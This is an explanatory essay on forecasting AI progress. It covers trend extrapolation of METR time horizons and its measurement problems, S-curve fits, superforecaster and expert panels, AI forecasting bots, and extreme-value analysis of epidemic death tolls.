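Any flexible curve can fit past data closely, so Epoch AI judges curves by how well they predict data not used to fit them. In April 2026 it compared eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured the error on later AI models, then added one more observation and repeated the process. Its main criterion was the error over the next six months.

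On three of four measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could show that progress had sped up but could not determine the exact rate. The fourth measure showed no speed-up. It was based on a test that allows only five attempts at writing working code and no outside tools.

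The choice of data points can also make progress appear to accelerate when it hasn't. If developers release models more often, a chart of releases looks steeper even when the best model isn't improving any faster. To guard against this, Epoch AI prepared its data in four ways, including one that tracks the best available performance each day, and reached the same broad conclusions with all four.

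Spotting a change of slope as it happens is harder. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested a detector on simulated data in which the rate of progress suddenly doubled. With a realistic amount of noise, the detector detected the change within two or three months. But it also raised false alarms in 38% of the simulations with no change, so a forecaster who switched to a steeper line at every alarm would often be wrong. In the real data, it identified a break in April 2024, when the yearly gain rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units.

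### When the measurements change

The doubling time of the time horizon depends on which years and tasks the forecaster includes. In January 2026, METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models (METR, 2026).

| Period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
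| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The estimates in the middle row changed because the new tasks lowered the horizons of old models and raised those of recent ones. Two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5 rose by 55%. The long-run figure held steady partly because METR kept its old estimates for models from before 2023. With data up to April 2026, METR's fit gave 188 days overall and 129 since 2023, according to a chart by Dror Poleg.

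*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared the two task sets on seven models that METR measured with both. One doubling on the old scale corresponded to 1.2 doublings on the new one, with an interval of 1.02 to 1.39. At that ratio, a doubling time of 165 days on the old scale would be 137 days on the new one. The change of tasks could therefore explain most of the apparent speed-up between the two columns for the years since 2023.

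METR was also running out of hard tasks. Only 31 of the 228 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. The January estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval starting below 3 hours. The upper limit was over 12 hours, down from 21 with the original tasks.

The next model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached about 12 hours, and METR (2026) tried other reasonable ways of analysing the same results. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model had done so well on a few machine-learning research tasks. When METR instead counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success, the estimated horizon fell to 9 hours, even though the model's record had improved. The real failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve flatter, which lengthened the estimated horizon because there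 was little data on long tasks to constrain the curve.

In April 2026, Lee warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that METR's time horizon chart might soon be obsolete. A month later, METR added a notice that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It tried to catch up with a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

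These doubts about individual horizons matter less for extrapolation, which depends on the slope of the trend. If METR had overestimated every task length by a factor of two, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) adds that its task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, or some 13 doublings. Even if the error were confined to the longest tasks, it would add only one false doubling to 13 real ones. One false doubling would matter a good deal over a short period with only four or five doublings, so the recent acceleration is harder to measure than the long-run trend.

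The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less stable. For example, counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger professionals did the harder tasks without more data from METR. If they did, the error would grow with task length and could change the doubling time.

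The most thorough re-analysis is *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026). METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equal on METR's chart. Their model predicted held-out results better than METR's on all 12 of their measures.

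They don't dispute the exponential trend. Their direct estimates of ability, made without converting it into human time, matched METR's horizons almost perfectly once rescaled. But they warn that tasks longer than the present maximum of about 30 hours may not keep the same relationship between human time and difficulty. If difficulty again barely rises with human time over some range of longer tasks, horizons could leap without much gain in ability, while a steep rise in difficulty could make steady progress look like a stall.

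Costa's audit found a different problem, a shortage of independent measurements. Of 62 AI systems in the public record he assembled up to August 2026, only seven had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. That is too few to work out how horizons depend on compute, so a forecaster who expects compute to grow more slowly can't tell from these data how horizons would change. METR had also produced 73% of the quantitative results. If its tasks are unrealistic or its sample of professionals is biased, as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* alleges, dozens of its data points share the fault. Costa concludes that forecasting is still possible, but that a forecast date depends on a particular version of a particular measuring system.

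### How errors grow with distance

In 2025 a forecaster could reasonably have believed that the time horizon would keep doubling every seven months, as it had over the long run, or about every four months, as it had recently. After a year, the faster trend multiplies the time horizon by 2^(12/4) = 8 and the slower one by 2^(12/7) = 3.3, so the two forecasts differ by a factor of 2.4. After three years the multiples are 512 and 35, and the forecasts differ by a factor of about 14.5. After T months they differ by a factor of 2^(T/4 − T/7), which grows exponentially.

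Forecasts of dates are less sensitive to the growth rate than forecasts of levels. If the horizon stands at 12 hours, reaching 167 hours, a month of human work, takes 3.8 doublings, or 15 months at the faster rate and 27 at the slower one. The two dates are only a year apart, but by the time the slower trend reaches 167 hours, the faster one is seven times higher. A company that needs to know roughly when AI will be able to do a certain job can tolerate this uncertainty much more easily than one whose profits depend on the exact level.

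Uncertainty about the growth rate also skews the forecast. Equal increases and decreases in the rate multiply or divide the level by the same factor, so the forecast range extends much further above the central estimate than below it. If the yearly growth rate, measured in natural logarithms, is normally distributed with standard deviation s, the level after T years is lognormal, and its logarithm has standard deviation sT. METR's interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023, treated as a 95% range, gives s of about 0.2. The table shows the results if the trend itself never changes.

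| Years ahead | 95% range around the median | Average as a multiple of the median | Chance of exceeding ten times the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a factor of 1.5 either way | 1.02 | practically none |
| 3 | a factor of 3.3 either way | 1.2 | 1 in 13,000 |
| 10 | a factor of about 50 either way | 8 | 13% |

At one year the distribution is narrow and nearly symmetrical. Compounding a modest error for ten years is alone enough to give it a fat tail. The average is then eight times the median, and only about 16% of outcomes lie above the average. The chance of exceeding 20 times the median is 7%, so doubling the threshold roughly halves the probability, as in a Pareto tail with α near 1.

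The same arithmetic explains why the 17-week projection for 2028 has a wide interval, from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The yearly gain could range from 0.45 to 0.67 units, a difference that grows to 0.66 units after three years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses a conversion formula in which the time horizon is proportional to e^(3.69C), so a difference of 0.66 units multiplies the horizon by about 11, roughly the ratio of 30 weeks to 2.6.

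These intervals assume that the trend stays exponential. The AI Futures timelines model, which forecasts when AI will be able to automate coding, instead includes a parameter for how far growth outpaces an exponential. According to METR's note on limitations, changing that parameter alone, on which there is little data, can move the forecast from 2028 to 2050.

### The S-curve dispute

Nothing grows exponentially forever. A common objection to extrapolating AI trends is that capability will follow an S-curve (or sigmoid), which starts like an exponential, then slows after an inflection point and flattens towards a ceiling.

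Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. Its inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, so by their estimate the slowdown had already begun. The curve's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but they acknowledge that this comparison isn't rigorous. METR fits its line to logarithms, so a 10% error counts equally for every model. The S-curve minimises errors in minutes, so the few models with the longest horizons have the most influence on its shape. Ge and colleagues also tested the S-curve only on the data used to fit it.

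New data soon went against this particular curve. A sigmoid reaches half its final height at the inflection point, and the best models of mid-2025 had horizons of about 100 minutes, so the fitted ceiling must be around 200 minutes. The preprint is dated 9 February 2026, and eleven days later METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart. Even the lowest of the estimates above for that model, 7 hours 11 minutes, is about twice the fitted ceiling.

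METR's general reply is that the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. The algebra supports this. If h is the current level and H the ceiling, an S-curve lies below the exponential it started on by a fraction h/H. At a tenth of the ceiling the shortfall is 10%, which nobody could detect when horizons are uncertain by a factor of two. The S-curve falls to half the exponential only at its inflection point, when half of all the growth has already happened. A ceiling may well exist, but we can't infer from that when growth will reach it.

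Ge and colleagues' argument is stronger than the curve they fitted. They model capability as a product of separate technologies, each with its own S-curve: one for the basic model and one for reasoning. While several technologies are improving at once, their growth rates add up. As each one matures, the combined rate drops a step, and after the last inflection point the product levels off. New technologies that arrive in time can hide the slowdown, so that a series of S-curves looks like one long exponential. On this view, anyone who extends METR's line is assuming that breakthroughs will keep coming.

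Extrapolators can accept that description, because the trend since 2019 already includes such breakthroughs. But the model contains only two technologies, which is little evidence of how reliably a third will arrive. Ge and colleagues claim only that the data cannot rule out either continued growth or a plateau, and they call continued exponential growth plausible. That seems right, and it means a good fit should give forecasters only limited confidence. With a doubling time of four months, a trend that is only 10% below its exponential would be at half the exponential's value about 13 months later.

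## The case for calibrated human and machine judgement

Many questions about AI have no trend to extrapolate. A forecaster asked whether OpenAI will file for a stock-market listing by March, or whether a US state will restrict data centres, has only some news and a few loosely similar cases to go on. Even where a trend exists, someone has to judge how far to trust it. Some people, and recently some AI systems, make these judgements measurably better than others. The case for calibrated judgement is that scoring forecasts identifies the better forecasters, and that pooling their forecasts improves accuracy further.

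The evidence is strongest for political and economic questions that resolve within about a year. Superforecasters beat their comparison groups by wide margins in the US intelligence tournaments. In a 2015 study led by the psychologist Barbara Mellers, they were as reliable 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters were at 60 days, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Pundits seldom enter such contests because they seldom attach a probability and a date to their predictions. Prediction markets are harder to beat. Dominus (2026) calculates in *The Copier Line* that on 57 questions from prediction platforms, the median forecast of 39 superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083, compared with 0.100 for the market price (lower is better). The sample is small, and the superforecasters had seen an earlier price.

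### How the method works

Good forecasters usually start from a base rate and adjust it a little for whatever is different this time. *FutureEval Spring Results* reproduces the instructions that the forecasting platform Metaculus gives its AI bots for doing this. The bot notes how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one scenario that leads to "no" and one that leads to "yes". It must then give the status quo extra weight because "the world changes slowly most of the time". This is sound advice for ordinary questions. In the spring 2026 tournament, 67% of the yes-or-no questions resolved as "no".

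Researchers select superforecasters for their results, regardless of credentials. Most current superforecasters finished in the top 2% in a year of the intelligence tournaments. Luck could explain one such finish, but Murphy and colleagues note that the group stayed accurate in later years, when lucky forecasters would have fallen back towards the average. Practice consists largely of seeing how each question came out and how one's score compares with other people's. Access to an AI assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo also made forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate in an experiment with 991 people, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*.

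Pooling works because people's separate errors partly cancel. Let f_i be each person's probability, f̄ the average of them all, and y the result (1 or 0). Then

average of (f_i − y)² = (f̄ − y)² + average of (f_i − f̄)²

The left-hand side is the average of the individual Brier scores, and the first term on the right is the score of the pooled forecast. The pooled forecast therefore never scores worse than its members do on average, and the gain equals the variance of their forecasts. If three people say 40%, 60% and 80% and the event happens, their scores average 0.187, while the pooled forecast of 60% scores 0.16. Pooling doesn't correct an error that everyone shares. If all three say 10%, the pooled forecast is also 10%. Tournaments often use the median instead of the mean, which a few extreme forecasts can't shift much.

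The scoring rule has to reward forecasters for reporting the probabilities they believe. The Brier score does this because lower scores are better and the expected score is lowest when the stated probability equals the true one. Metaculus uses a logarithmic rule with the same property. When an event happens, one team's score against another is 100 × ln(a/b), where a and b are the probabilities the first and second team gave it. Saying 5% instead of 1% earns 161 points, about ten times as much as saying 70% instead of 60%. Under the Brier score the two improvements are worth about the same, so the logarithmic rule gives much more weight to differences between forecasts of unlikely events that happen.

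### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

AI has often surprised people, which makes it a hard test for a method that favours the status quo. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one such test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. It recruited 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics, and took them through four stages of forecasting and debate. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the institute rewarded accurate forecasts and arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

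By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had come due. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (contest mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
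| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These forecasters were too optimistic about some climate technologies, so they were not cautious about all new technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups were also too optimistic about the price of green hydrogen.

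Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute says these rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was enough to give weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule.

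The institute had also hoped to use forecasters' short-range accuracy to judge whose views of distant risks, including human extinction, deserved the most trust. It found no relationship between forecasters' short-range accuracy and their views of those risks.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute's next project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, began in June 2025. The institute plans to survey the same people every month for at least three years. The first three surveys drew on 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The institute also surveyed 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

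Each survey has five or six questions with written rules for how they will resolve. When a question asks for a quantity, panellists usually give the values they think the outcome has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, and there are prizes for accuracy and for good written reasons. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey and the median superforecaster spent 90.

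Some groups were more likely to respond than others, which could bias the results. Among the experts who responded, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, compared with 14% of those invited. Staff of leading AI companies made up 8% of respondents but 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to match the invitation list, and the main results changed little. The four kinds of expert also gave similar forecasts. About half of the total variation came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from the uncertainty each expert expressed.

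One early question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030 and asked what share of the panel would then pick each one as closest to reality. Critics objected that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress, such as AI that can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. A co-author of the paper, speaking personally and not for the institute, replied that anyone who expected less could still choose slow as the nearest match. That seems fair, but it means readers can't tell from the answers who expected the slow scenario and who expected almost no progress.

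The critics had a better point about how the institute reported the results. The paper presented the average answers, 23% for rapid and 28% for slow, as the probabilities of those scenarios, when they were predictions of the share of panellists who would choose each one. Someone who is certain that 30% of the panel will choose slow gives the same answer as someone who is roughly guessing 30%. The institute accepted the criticism and reworded the paper to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. A comment under the launch post, Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, confirms that the institute corrected the post too.

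### Forecasts that have come due

Several of the panel's capability forecasts now have at least partial results. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who sits on the panel, compares some of its forecasts and his own with events up to October 2026. The coding forecasts in the table come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, and the time-horizon forecasts come from the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

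| Measure | Panel's median forecasts | Todd's forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (problems that might take a doctoral student days) | Experts 75% and public 50% by 2030 | 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems (programming) | Experts 14% in 2026, 33% by end of 2030 | 23% by end of 2026 | 33% around the end of 2025, or 53% by Todd's count |
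| 80% time horizon | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3, by end of 2026 | 6 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May 2026 |

The coding result deserves some caution. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the experts' forecast for 2030 by solving five. The problems also change over time, which may be why Todd's figure is higher. Even so, the experts made their forecast between 20 November and 20 December 2025, and GPT-5.2 reached it within weeks.

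The time-horizon forecast shows more clearly what went wrong, because the median expert's answer matched the slower of two available trends. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. Doubling every seven months, as in METR's long-run trend, would bring it to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, exactly the median expert's answer. Doubling every four months, the faster recent pace, would bring it to 6.4 hours, close to Todd's forecast. Before the survey closed, METR published a result for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model that nearly reached the experts' year-end figure.

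Todd gives much the same explanation for his own earlier errors. At the start of 2025 he did not know whether the faster pace would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the two trends. He also misread low benchmark scores. On the S-shaped curve that links capability to score, going from 2% to 4% takes over three times as much progress as going from 10% to 12%. He says his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes.

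Some forecasters did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores a survey that asked for forecasts one year ahead. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasts were also about right for RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, but the median was 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, and about 13 points too low on OSWorld, which tests simple computer use. These forecasters had an advantage on FrontierMath because an OpenAI model had just raised the top score from 2% to 24%.

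Nearly everyone missed the progress in mathematics. In December 2024, a survey asked over 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when AI would solve an unsolved problem of the Millennium Prize kind. Their median estimate was about 2054. The prize covers seven famous problems chosen in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one of them. In 2025 the panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040, and a quarter of the experts put it below 30%. Todd's own estimate was 7% by the end of 2027. In the summer of 2026, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten, leading human and AI forecasters still gave a 5% chance that AI would do it that year.

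On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Live Science's *'Predatory behavior'* reports a bitter dispute about whether the company had raced to beat two mathematicians who were already working on the problem. On 20 November one of them, Levent Alpöge, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis developed with Anthropic's AI. ERR's *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi* reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof. Who gets the credit doesn't affect the forecasts, because AI did much of the work in both cases.

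### One large miss, or the wrong method?

Some forecasting researchers think these errors need no special explanation. Astral Codex Ten reports their view that AI capabilities rise and fall together, so a forecaster who misjudges the overall pace will be wrong on every benchmark. The superforecasters gave each of the four tournament outcomes a probability, read here as the chance of progress at least that fast. If the outcomes were independent, these probabilities imply a chance of about one in 32,000 that all four would happen, which would discredit any forecaster. If a single underlying pace drove all four, the chance could be as high as 2.3%, the probability of the least likely outcome, and good forecasters will sometimes see an event that unlikely happen. On this view, they should keep their methods and expect future errors in both directions.

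Other researchers think the usual method, starting from a base rate, works less well for AI than elsewhere. Astral Codex Ten suggests that reasoning from a big idea, which normally does worse than that method, may do better here. The big idea is scaling, the theory that AI keeps improving predictably as developers add computing power and data. The 5% forecast fits this account well, because one solution in 26 years is a base rate of about 4% a year, and 5% is that rate with a small adjustment. A forecaster who looked instead at how fast FrontierMath scores were climbing would have had reason to give a much higher probability. Todd also found that the heads of AI companies, whom superforecasters might class with the pundits, had been only a little too optimistic.

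The evidence so far is biased. A forecast of 75% by 2030 can prove too low at any time, but it can't be shown to be too high until 2030. The same goes for a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Any scoring in 2026 will therefore turn up more underestimates than overestimates, even if the panel is perfectly calibrated. Todd also chose which forecasts to discuss. Questions whose fixed date has passed are a fairer test, and of the four described above from Epoch AI's survey, two had good forecasts and two had clear underestimates.

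The timing of the errors suggests more than a single miss. The institute published the tournament's failures in September 2025, yet the panel's coding forecasts that winter were still far too low. The following spring, actual results nearly overtook the panel's time-horizon forecasts before the survey closed. Forecasters who had misjudged the pace of AI once had several chances to correct the mistake. The repeated errors seem unlikely to be bad luck alone, but they do not show that base rates are unreliable in general.

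The problem seems to be which base rate forecasters choose. They could use how often mathematicians solve these problems or how often AI progress has kept up its recent pace, and the two lead to opposite forecasts.

Better data could settle the matter. If the panel answers new questions every year, each with a fixed date, a calibrated median should be too low about half the time. If the years were independent, the chance of it being too low five years in a row would be one in 32. Researchers could also register a simple trend forecast alongside each of the panel's answers and score both. They could use the panel's written reasons, which ran to 1.7 million words after three surveys, to check whether people who argued from scaling forecast more accurately than people who argued from precedent. A slowdown would be the most informative result, because believers in scaling have not yet had to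 forecast through one.

### AI forecasters

AI systems now make forecasts of this kind. Most consist of an ordinary leading model inside a program that guides it through a long research process, as Alexander (2026) explains in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. The better ones search repeatedly, work out base rates explicitly and combine several runs. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with one of the firms, attributes their success to thoroughness. He says an AI can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week, so it has less need for the hunches people use as shortcuts.

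The cleanest comparison is FutureEval, in which Metaculus gives the same live questions to a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. The bots can't see the professionals' answers. In the second quarter of 2025, the bot team scored −20 points per question against the professionals, meaning it typically gave the actual outcome about 82% of the probability that the professionals gave it. By spring 2026 the gap had narrowed to 1.25 points. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12, much worse than the best ten, so adding weak forecasters to a pool can make it less accurate.

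AIs also took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup that ended in September 2026, against hundreds of entrants.

Results from ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's own test, are similar but harder to interpret. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction platforms. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. However, the human forecasts date from 2024, and the AIs have answered different questions since then. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, objected to this in *Not So Fast* and asked whether the AIs were partly copying market prices.

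Dominus's analysis gives that worry some support. Forecasters on ForecastBench see a recent market price for each platform question, and 442 of the 527 entries he tested did worse than the market. After correcting for the number of tests, he could not show that any entry beat it. The institute's basic models, which lack the tools of the best systems, score 68 on its index when they see the price but only 51.5 without it, barely better than answering 50% every time. The superforecasters saw prices too, so access to them favours neither side, but it makes a high score weak evidence of independent judgement.

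Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports a panel's median dates for AI to beat the superforecasters' score: 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. A linear extrapolation made in October 2025 projected parity in November 2026, only about four months later than it happened. Parity is a lower bar than beating the superforecasters, so the panel may still be right.

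### What AI forecasters have yet to prove

All these results concern questions with clear answers in the near future. Policymakers more often want answers to conditional questions about what would happen if they did something, such as whether licensing AI models would make a serious accident less likely. Astral Codex Ten reports that AIs did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. The institute is now preparing a new test.

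Even a good conditional forecast may not reveal a cause. For example, governments might introduce licensing because accidents are increasing, and then licensing would be correlated with more accidents even if it prevented some. AIs could in principle forecast many combinations of circumstances and compare cases that differ only in the policy. To test this, the institute is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, which they can't do with history.

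Long-range forecasts are hard to test for a different reason, since a 25-year forecast can't be scored until 25 years have passed. AI models can be tested on past events instead, but only if they don't know what happened, and telling them to ignore what they know isn't enough. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment in which models given that instruction had Brier scores that differed by 52% from those of models that did not know the outcomes.

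AI forecasters have so far made the same error about AI progress as human forecasters, and both gave the 5% forecast for a Millennium Prize problem. Pooling more forecasts won't help if they all start from the same base rates. Researchers at the institute told Astral Codex Ten that instructing an AI to adopt the outlook of people who expect very rapid progress doesn't work either, because it raises all its estimates about AI without working out what such a world would be like. One could instead ask it to assume rapid progress and forecast the effects of a policy, but AIs have not yet shown that they can answer such conditional questions well.

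## The case for studying the tail instead of predicting the event

Forecasters improve through frequent feedback, but catastrophes provide very little of it. Studying the tail is useful because people can prepare for a disaster without predicting its date or size. Dutch engineers, for example, use the pattern of past extreme floods to decide how high to build dykes, without knowing what year the next great storm surge will come.

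Epidemics show why extremes matter. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, collected 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed about 1,000 people or more. The median epidemic killed 76,000 people, but the average was 4.9 million. Three of the 72 (the Black Death, the Plague of Justinian and the Spanish flu) account for 74% of the deaths, so someone could understand the other 69 perfectly and still know little about the total.

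### Fitting a tail step by step

According to extreme value theory, the values above a high enough threshold roughly follow the same family of curves, the generalized Pareto distribution, for a large class of distributions, whatever the smaller values look like. The forecaster can therefore ignore the small events and fit a curve to the large ones.

The first step is to choose the threshold, u. If it is too low, ordinary events distort the fit, and if it is too high, too few events remain. To help choose it, analysts often plot, for each possible threshold, the average amount by which larger events exceed it. With a fat tail, the points rise in a roughly straight line once the threshold is high enough.

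The second step is to fit the curve to the events above u:

P(X > x, given X > u) = (1 + ξ(x − u)/β)^(−1/ξ)

Here β sets the scale and ξ sets the shape. For a fat tail, the tail index α is 1/ξ. Multiplying the formula by the share of all events that exceed u gives the overall exceedance probability.

The last step is to estimate the expected excess, which is how far an event above some higher level v will exceed it on average:

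E(X − v, given X > v) = (β + ξ(v − u))/(1 − ξ), for ξ below 1

At ξ = 0.5, raising v by a million adds a million to the expected excess. At ξ = 0.9, it adds nine million, and when ξ is 1 or more, the expected excess is infinite.

You can do a small fit with a calculator. At high thresholds β is close to ξu, so the curve becomes an ordinary Pareto tail. The best estimate of ξ is then the average of ln(x/u) over the values x above the threshold u. Eight of the 72 epidemics killed more than 5 million people.

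| Epidemic | Deaths (millions) | ln(deaths ÷ 5 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Black Death | 137.5 | 3.31 |
| Plague of Justinian | 62.5 | 2.53 |
| Spanish flu | 58.5 | 2.46 |
| HIV/AIDS | 30 | 1.79 |
| Third plague pandemic | 18.5 | 1.31 |
| Cocoliztli epidemic of 1545–1548 | 10 | 0.69 |
| Antonine Plague | 7.5 | 0.41 |
| Smallpox in Mexico, 1520 | 6.5 | 0.26 |

The logarithms add up to 12.76, so ξ is about 1.6 and α about 0.63. This means that a death toll at least twice as high is only about a third less likely. The standard error of ξ is large, at roughly 1.6/√8, or 0.56.

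Cirillo and Taleb used the full formula with a threshold of 200,000 deaths, which left 25 epidemics. They found almost the same ξ, 1.62, with a standard error of 0.52, and a β of about 1.17 million. Their curve implies that 4.8 of the 72 epidemics should have killed more than 10 million people and 1.2 of them more than 100 million. The actual numbers are five and one. The curve also implies that about one in 250 epidemics of this kind would kill more than a billion people, which has never happened.

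### Why the average of a record is too low

When a distribution has a fat tail, much of its true mean comes from events larger than any yet recorded, which a sample average leaves out. Most records therefore understate the mean, though a few overstate it because they happen to include an extremely large event. Removing the Black Death from a record of 72 epidemics lowers the average from 4.9 million deaths to 3.0 million.

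Since the fitted α is below 1, the theoretical mean is infinite, which makes no sense for a death toll. Cirillo and Taleb deal with this by stretching the scale so that the physical limit moves to infinity. If L is the smallest toll considered and H the largest possible one (7.7 billion, the world's population in 2020), they replace each toll Y with

Z = L − H ln((H − Y)/(H − L))

This barely changes tolls far below the limit, so the Black Death goes from 137.5 million to 138.7 million. It stretches tolls close to the limit much more, and 7 billion becomes about 18.5 billion. Cirillo and Taleb fit the tail to the stretched values, which have no upper limit, and then convert the result back into deaths. This gives a finite "shadow mean", so called because it can't be seen directly in the data.

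They report a shadow mean of 20.1 million deaths for epidemics above the threshold, compared with an observed average of 13.9 million. For all epidemics in their range, the mean rises from 4.9 to 7 million. These corrections seem too small given their own parameters. Averaging the fitted curve over all epidemics above the threshold, with the same limit, gives about 57 million, and nearly nine tenths of that comes from the part of the curve beyond the deadliest epidemic on record, where there are no data.

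### How little the data can settle

Cirillo and Taleb tested their fit by randomly changing every death toll by up to 20%, and by leaving out up to seven epidemics at a time. They made 10,000 altered copies of the data for each test, and ξ consistently implied an infinite mean. This shows that the result isn't caused by imprecise historical figures, but a curve of the wrong type could pass the same tests.

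Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, argued that a lognormal distribution, which has a finite mean, fits equally well. He used the fitted lognormal to simulate 72 epidemics, and the simulated data showed the same patterns that Cirillo and Taleb had taken as signs of an infinite mean. A statistical test could not reject the Pareto tail for the 21 largest epidemics, but the lognormal fitted significantly better once smaller ones were included. Corral also found that the estimate of α keeps rising with the threshold. The small fit above has the same problem, with α rising from 0.48 for epidemics above 1 million deaths to 0.63 above 5 million and 0.88 above 20 million.

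The disagreement matters less in practice than in theory, because anyone planning for epidemics should expect worse than the historical record on either curve. Even if no toll can exceed the world's population, Corral's lognormal has a mean of about 14 million deaths per epidemic, nearly three times the sample average. Neither curve gives a precise estimate of how much worse to expect.

The epidemic record covers 2,500 years. Most records are far shorter, and rare events are usually missing from them. An event with a yearly chance of 1 in 200 is absent from about 90% of 20-year records, because 0.995^20 is 0.905. A record must cover about 600 years to have a 95% chance of including the event at least once. Taleb gives a similar rule of thumb: to estimate how often something happens, you need a record about three times as long as the usual gap between events.

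A record without disasters is also compatible with a high risk. By the usual 95% standard, twenty years without a disaster can't rule out a yearly chance of 13%, and four years, roughly the time since ChatGPT's release, can't rule out 50%.

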